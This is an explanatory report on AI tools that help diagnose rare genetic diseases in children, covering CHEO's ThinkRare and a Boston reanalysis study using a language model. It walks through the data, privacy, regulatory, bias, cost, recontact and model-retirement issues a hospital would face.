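The University of Ottawa's *World-first AI algorithm at CHEO speeds rare-disease diagnoses for kids* describes ThinkRare as a "rules-based" algorithm that uses about 300,000 patient charts. Experts chose patterns that suggest a rare genetic disease, such as visits to many specialists. When a child's chart matches these patterns, ThinkRare prompts the care team to review it and consider a referral, but it does not suggest which disease the child has.

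CHEO first ran the program in late 2023 on files going back to 2018 and began daily searches in early 2024, according to CHEO Research Institute's *CHEO Hopes to Share World-First AI Algorithm to Diagnose Rare Disease* (2024). It typically flagged five to ten children a month. Six of the first eight who had genome-wide sequencing received a diagnosis. This type of test usually leads to a diagnosis for about one child in three.

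By August 2026 the total had reached 21 diagnoses, with a success rate of 70 percent, which implies about 30 children with results. Because the group is small, the confidence interval is wide, from roughly 51 to 85 percent, but the rate is probably still well above one in three.

ThinkRare's 70 percent is not comparable with Boston's 4.8 percent, because most of ThinkRare's patients were presumably having their first broad genetic test, while every patient in Boston had already had an analysis that failed to find a diagnosis. The 70 percent also leaves out most of the children the program flagged. At five to ten a month, it would have flagged about 120 to 240 in the two years to early 2026, but CHEO Research Institute (2026) reported in February that only 41 had gone on to a genetics referral. Clinicians may have dismissed many of the others for good reasons, and some may already have been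 under investigation. If clinicians mainly referred the most obvious cases, the program's accuracy is lower than 70 percent.

About three in ten of the children ThinkRare sends for testing get no diagnosis, and a tool like the copilot could recheck their data as knowledge grows. The next version of ThinkRare will also use language models to read doctors' notes and reports that the present rules can't search. This may help it find children whose symptoms appear only in those documents. It will not fully correct for gaps in the records. Alexandre White-Brown, who manages the program, said these gaps are probably worse for children who are not white or who live in rural areas.

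ThinkRare is further along than the copilot in reaching other hospitals. In February 2026, McMaster Children's Hospital in Ontario was finishing its own validation and connecting the program to its records. Two hospitals in Alberta, Alberta Children's Hospital and Stollery Children's Hospital, were planning how to introduce it. CHEO has not reported any diagnoses from these three hospitals.

ThinkRare's progress gives some idea of how long the copilot might take. Research on ThinkRare began in 2020 or 2021, and daily use in Ottawa followed about three years later. Two years after that, the first partner hospital was still finishing its checks, even though the program used fixed rules and CHEO wanted to give it away. Ivan Terekhov, who helps lead the program, said that "every hospital works differently", so the team has to adapt the software to each one. CHEO says it needs more funding to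 continue, and regulators will have to approve the program before it can spread across the country.

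## What would a hospital need before using such a tool in ordinary care?

A hospital would need usable old data, a lawful way to share that data with a model, specialists to judge the answers, and someone responsible for calling the family. In the United States, the software would probably count as a medical device, and in the European Union it would need outside certification. Access to a model is easiest to arrange, but it may not last. OpenAI withdrew o3 Deep Research from its service for developers five weeks after the Boston paper came out.

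An imaginary patient illustrates these requirements. A regional hospital with no research center tested a girl's exome in 2016, when she was six, because she had weak muscles and was late to speak. The laboratory found no cause. Her parents are from Ghana, and neither gave a sample. She is now 16 and has begun to have seizures.

### Finding her data

The hospital first has to find out what the laboratory kept. The written report of a negative test is no use for reanalysis. A list of her variants would be enough for the Boston method, but only the raw sequencing data would let newer software find variants that the old software missed. US laboratories have to keep most test records for only two years, so a file from 2016 may no longer exist. In that case the hospital would have to sequence her again, which might be better anyway because current methods cover more of the genome.

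If a list of variants exists, someone has to shorten it to fit the model's limit. OpenAI's *o3-deep-research*, the model's product page, lists a limit of 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) that the model could hold at once. A table of 10,000 variants with 20 columns has 200,000 entries, many of which take more than one token. The hospital therefore needs an analyst who knows which rows and columns are safe to remove.

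Her recorded symptoms also need updating. The notes from 2016 describe a six-year-old with weak muscles, and a search based on them would miss her seizures, which may be the best clue. A clinician has to read the later records and translate the symptoms into standard codes.

The missing samples from her parents may be the biggest gap. A child typically has only about one *de novo* variant in the protein-coding part of the genome. An analyst can pick it out quickly with data from both parents, but otherwise it looks like any of the hundreds of rare inherited variants. The hospital would have to contact both parents, explain the test, get their consent and pay to sequence two more people.

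### Sending a genome to an outside company

The Boston team took the sensible precaution of removing names and other identifying details, and OpenAI says that no protected health information left approved environments. But a genome can still identify a person after the name is removed. Zhen Lin, Art Owen and Russ Altman calculated in *Genomic Research and Human Subject Privacy* (2004) that 30 to 80 independent positions in the genome are enough to single out one person.

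To identify someone from their genetic data, a person also needs other DNA to compare it with, and genealogy websites have made this easier. In *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches* (2018), Yaniv Erlich and colleagues studied a database of 1.28 million people and estimated that about 60 percent of searches for Americans of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. Family trees, an age and a place can then narrow the search to one person.

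A filtered table is safer than a whole genome because it leaves out most of the common variants that genealogy searches use. But it still contains rare variants that the girl shares with relatives, along with her age, sex and unusual symptoms. Giving a model the full genome and medical record, as Shringarpure hopes to do, would remove much of this protection.

US hospitals must follow HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. They can treat data as de-identified if they remove 18 types of identifier or if an expert finds that the risk of identification is very small. The list includes fingerprints and "any other unique identifying" characteristic but does not mention DNA sequences, so an expert's assessment is the more cautious choice. A hospital can also send identifiable data to a company that helps it treat patients, without asking each patient for permission, if the company signs a contract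 to protect the data. This may be the more honest approach for ordinary care, because the hospital has to link any finding back to the patient.

A hospital in the European Union would still have to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) after replacing the patient's name with a code, because the hospital can reverse the code. The GDPR gives genetic data special protection. The hospital needs a legal basis such as medical care or explicit consent, a contract with the company and, for a project like this, normally a written assessment of the risks. It needs further safeguards if the data leave the EU. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but they were still under negotiation according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case.

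A model that searches the web could also put a patient's rare variant and three unusual symptoms into a query to an outside website, a risk that a contract with the model's maker may not cover. A hospital could limit the model to approved databases or run a model on its own computers.

### Does the software need approval in the United States?

Under US law, software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the FDA, the US agency that regulates medical devices, explains how the agency interprets them. The right-hand column shows how the criteria apply to software like Boston's.

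| To be exempt, the software must | Would reanalysis software qualify? |
|---|---|
| Not analyze medical images, signals or patterns | No, because a list of genetic variants counts as a pattern |
| Work with medical information, such as symptoms and published studies | Only in part, because the variant list does not count as medical information |
| Support a professional's decision without replacing or directing it | Probably, if it offers possibilities for a specialist to consider |
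| Let the professional check the basis for its advice | Possibly, if it shows its evidence and its limits |

The software fails the first criterion. The FDA defines patterns to include sets of variants that analysts have "filtered to represent disease-associated variations", and the Boston table nearly fits that description. The agency considers software a device if it judges the clinical relevance of such variants. The model's written explanations could help the software meet the fourth criterion, but it has to meet all four.

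The FDA may treat a tool differently when a doctor uses it to ask about a single known result. One of the FDA's examples of exempt software lets a doctor enter the result of an authorized lung cancer mutation test and see which approved drugs match it. Reanalysis is different because nobody yet knows which variant matters.

If software counts as a device, its developer may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective before marketing it, but device status alone does not bar hospitals from using it. The guidance is not legally binding and does not specify how much evidence a tool like this would need. Whether software counts as a device depends largely on its intended use, and OpenAI has stated that it does not endorse using its products for diagnosis. The responsibility for showing safety and effectiveness would therefore probably fall on whoever turns a general model into a genetics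 tool, such as the Manton Center with its copilot.

A hospital with its own clinical laboratory might also be able to argue that software it builds for its own use is part of its testing service. In 2024, the FDA issued a rule to bring tests that laboratories design and run themselves under its device regulations. A federal court struck the rule down in March 2025, and the FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) restored the earlier wording. The later guidance on decision support does not settle whether the hospital's argument is correct, and the argument would be weaker for a tool that one hospital supplies to many others.

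A hospital choosing a tool can still use the fourth criterion as a checklist. The FDA recommends that developers describe the data their software needs, report how well it worked in different groups of patients, and have it point out missing or corrupted data. In one FDA example, a program trained on 100,000 mammography cases from 10 sites fails the criterion partly because doctors cannot tell whether its developers tested it on cases they had not used to build it. The Boston tests on solved cases have a similar weakness, since the team also used those cases to improve the prompt.

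### What applies in Europe?

In the EU, the software would come under the regulation on in vitro diagnostics, which covers tests on samples taken from the body. The regulation has four risk classes, from A to D. According to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, examples in EU guidance put software that helps diagnose diabetes or screens cervical smears in class C, the second highest. Human genetic testing is also in class C. Developers must have class C software certified by a notified body, an independent organization that checks products before they go on sale.

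The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Most medical AI that needs a notified body is high-risk, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a guide to the official advice on how the two laws apply together. The same notified body may be able to check both sets of requirements.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products until August 2, 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The diagnostics regulation already applies, so the delay doesn't permit a hospital to use an uncertified tool. The hospital also has to take steps now to support its staff's understanding of AI.

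Software already on the market by August 2028 does not have to meet the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. Replacing the language model inside it might well count as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same, which could affect tools sold to public hospitals.

European hospitals that meet certain conditions can build diagnostic software for their own patients without review by a notified body, but they can't pass it on to other institutions. That would suit a large university hospital but not the girl's hospital, which has nobody to build the software.

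### Her ancestry and the reference data

Analysts need data from people with ancestry similar to the patient's so they can filter out harmless common variants. In version 4 of gnomAD, a widely used database of about 807,000 people, more than three-quarters have European ancestry and fewer than 5 percent have African ancestry.

Suppose that one in 100 people of West African ancestry, and almost no one else, carries a harmless variant. If that group makes up 5 percent of a database, only about one in 2,000 people in the database will have the variant, so it will look rare. Analysts can reduce the problem by checking the frequency within each ancestry group, but a small or mixed group may not represent people from Ghana well. The girl's table will therefore probably contain more harmless variants that look suspicious, giving the model more chances to make a persuasive case for the wrong one.

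Arjun Manrai and colleagues found real misdiagnoses of this kind in *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities* (2016). They examined variants that laboratories had linked to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. Several patients, all of African or unspecified ancestry, had received positive results for variants later found to be benign. These variants were much more common among Black Americans than white Americans. The researchers' simulations suggested that including even a small number of Black Americans in the original comparison groups would probably have prevented the mistakes.

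A language model can repeat such errors if it relies on an old paper or database entry that still lists the variant as harmful. It can also miss a true cause because researchers have published little about patients like this girl. OpenAI's account of the Boston study gives no results by ancestry, so it does not show how large either problem was.

A hospital with 200 old cases would expect only about 10 diagnoses in total, too few to measure the difference by itself, so several hospitals would have to combine their results. The European Union has made this somewhat easier by letting hospitals that use AI process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias.

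### Who pays, and who does the work?

Computing would probably be a small part of the cost. OpenAI lists o3 Deep Research at $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a case that used a million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens would cost $12, and a backlog of 200 such cases would cost $2,400, plus any search fees.

Specialists' time would cost more. At the pace of Solve-RD's specialists, two reviewers would need about 64 to 190 hours in total to review the candidates from 200 cases, which would cost roughly $6,400 to $19,000 at an illustrative $100 an hour. At Boston's yield, the hospital could expect nine or ten diagnoses, or about six excluding rediscoveries. The cost estimate leaves out follow-up laboratory tests and counseling, as well as the work of finding and preparing the old data, which may be the hardest part for a hospital without a research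 center.

It is often unclear who would pay for reanalysis. The US has billing codes for re-evaluating an existing exome or genome, but insurers are not obliged to pay for it. At OpenAI's July event, Alan Beggs said that insurers had been slow to pay even for the first test, although it now costs less than $1,000, a fraction of the price of a typical MRI scan. He was speaking from experience and gave no figures on coverage. Australia's public insurance has covered reanalysis for some childhood conditions since 2020, which gives laboratories there a reason to offer it.

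A hospital that is paid for each service would run an automatic repeat search at its own expense, because no doctor has ordered it and no patient has come in. The hospital could bill only for what came afterward, such as a test to confirm a variant, and some of that work might also go unpaid. For example, Medicare, the US program mainly for older people, has historically not let genetic counselors bill it directly.

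Even with enough money, a hospital may struggle to hire genetics specialists. The US Government Accountability Office estimated that the country had about 1,240 certified medical geneticists and 4,700 genetic counselors in 2019, or one geneticist for every 265,000 people. Catherine Brownstein, who spent six years of her PhD on a single family, told Spichak that there are "simply not enough geneticists in this world" to investigate every case thoroughly.

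The girl's hospital could pay a larger center to review its candidates. This would be better than asking a local pediatrician to judge unfamiliar genes, but the larger center would have to find time for the reviews when its own patients are already waiting.

### Who has to call her?

A hospital would need to decide in advance who is responsible for acting on the results of a rerun. By the time a rerun finds a convincing variant in a gene that researchers linked to seizures in 2025, the doctor who ordered the first test may have retired, the laboratory may have a new owner and the family may have moved. Without that decision, each of them could reasonably assume that someone else will act.

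Professional guidance covers only part of what a hospital would need. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG), which helped write the criteria for grading variants, published two relevant statements in 2019. It encourages laboratories to have a policy on reanalysis and describes roles for the laboratory, the ordering clinician and the patient, who should keep their contact details up to date.

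In recommendations also from 2019, the European Society of Human Genetics calls recontacting patients about important new findings justifiable and, where possible, desirable. It describes this as a shared responsibility that should respect the patient's earlier consent and be affordable for the health system. Neither society asks hospitals to keep searching every old case indefinitely. That is realistic given how few specialists there are, but many patients hear about new knowledge only if they ask.

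Automatic reruns make it harder for a hospital to defend doing nothing. Without them, it could say that it did not know about the new gene. Once its software has flagged the variant, the information is in the hospital's own system, and a family that learns of it years later will ask why nobody called. Whether the hospital would be legally liable depends on the country and often on the facts of the case.

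Before a hospital starts rerunning old cases, it should name the person who reads each alert, set a deadline for the review and specify who contacts the family if the original doctor has left. The procedure should also cover cases where new evidence weakens an earlier diagnosis rather than producing a new one.

A hospital would also need to address consent. The girl's parents agreed to the test when she was six, but she will soon be an adult and may have her own view about further searches. The family should also decide in advance whether they want to hear about unrelated risks, such as the breast cancer variant that Beggs's team found while looking for the cause of a child's illness.

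### When the company replaces the model

OpenAI was already retiring the model used in the Boston study when the results appeared. The dates below come mainly from *Deprecations*, the company's list of products it is retiring.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 26, 2025 | Date of the listed version of o3 Deep Research |
| April 22, 2026 | OpenAI announces that it will withdraw the model |
| June 18, 2026 | NEJM AI publishes the Boston study |
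| July 23, 2026 | OpenAI shuts down access for developers |
| December 11, 2026 | OpenAI is due to shut down the standard o3 model for developers |

*o3-deep-research*, a page on an unofficial website that tracks Microsoft's cloud services, lists the model as available on Microsoft's cloud until December 26, 2026. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange continued access to a retired model. But a hospital starting now would have little reason to build a service around o3 Deep Research.

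OpenAI promises at least three months' notice before retiring specialized models of this kind, which is short for a hospital. ThinkRare's first partner was still finishing its checks about two years after daily use began in Ottawa. If a hospital took that long to approve a language model, the developer could retire it before any patient benefited.

OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for o3. It may well find more diagnoses, but the Boston team wrote its prompt to address o3's mistakes. A model that followed the prompt's warnings more strictly might miss cases like the 22q11.2 deletion, which o3 solved, even if its average score rose.

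The hospital should therefore keep a set of solved cases and run them again whenever the model or the prompt changes. The set should include unusual cases and patients of different ancestries, and the team should not use it to improve the prompt. It also has to be reasonably large, because even if a new model gets all of 50 cases right, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6 percent.

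A hospital would be wise to keep its prompts and tests on its own systems, because OpenAI had scheduled a November 30, 2026 shutdown of its platform for running such tests and its service for storing reusable prompts.

Each analysis also needs an audit log that records the model, the version of the prompt, the patient data, the papers the model found and the reviewers' decision. If doctors return to the girl's case in 2029, they may not be able to repeat the 2026 analysis, because the model will probably no longer be available. The log would still show whether the reviewers rejected the right variant or the model never named it.

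A newer specialized model may not be available for patient care. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Rosalind, which it designed for biological research, but only to approved organizations for their internal research. The girl's hospital would need approval to use it, and her care would not count as internal research.
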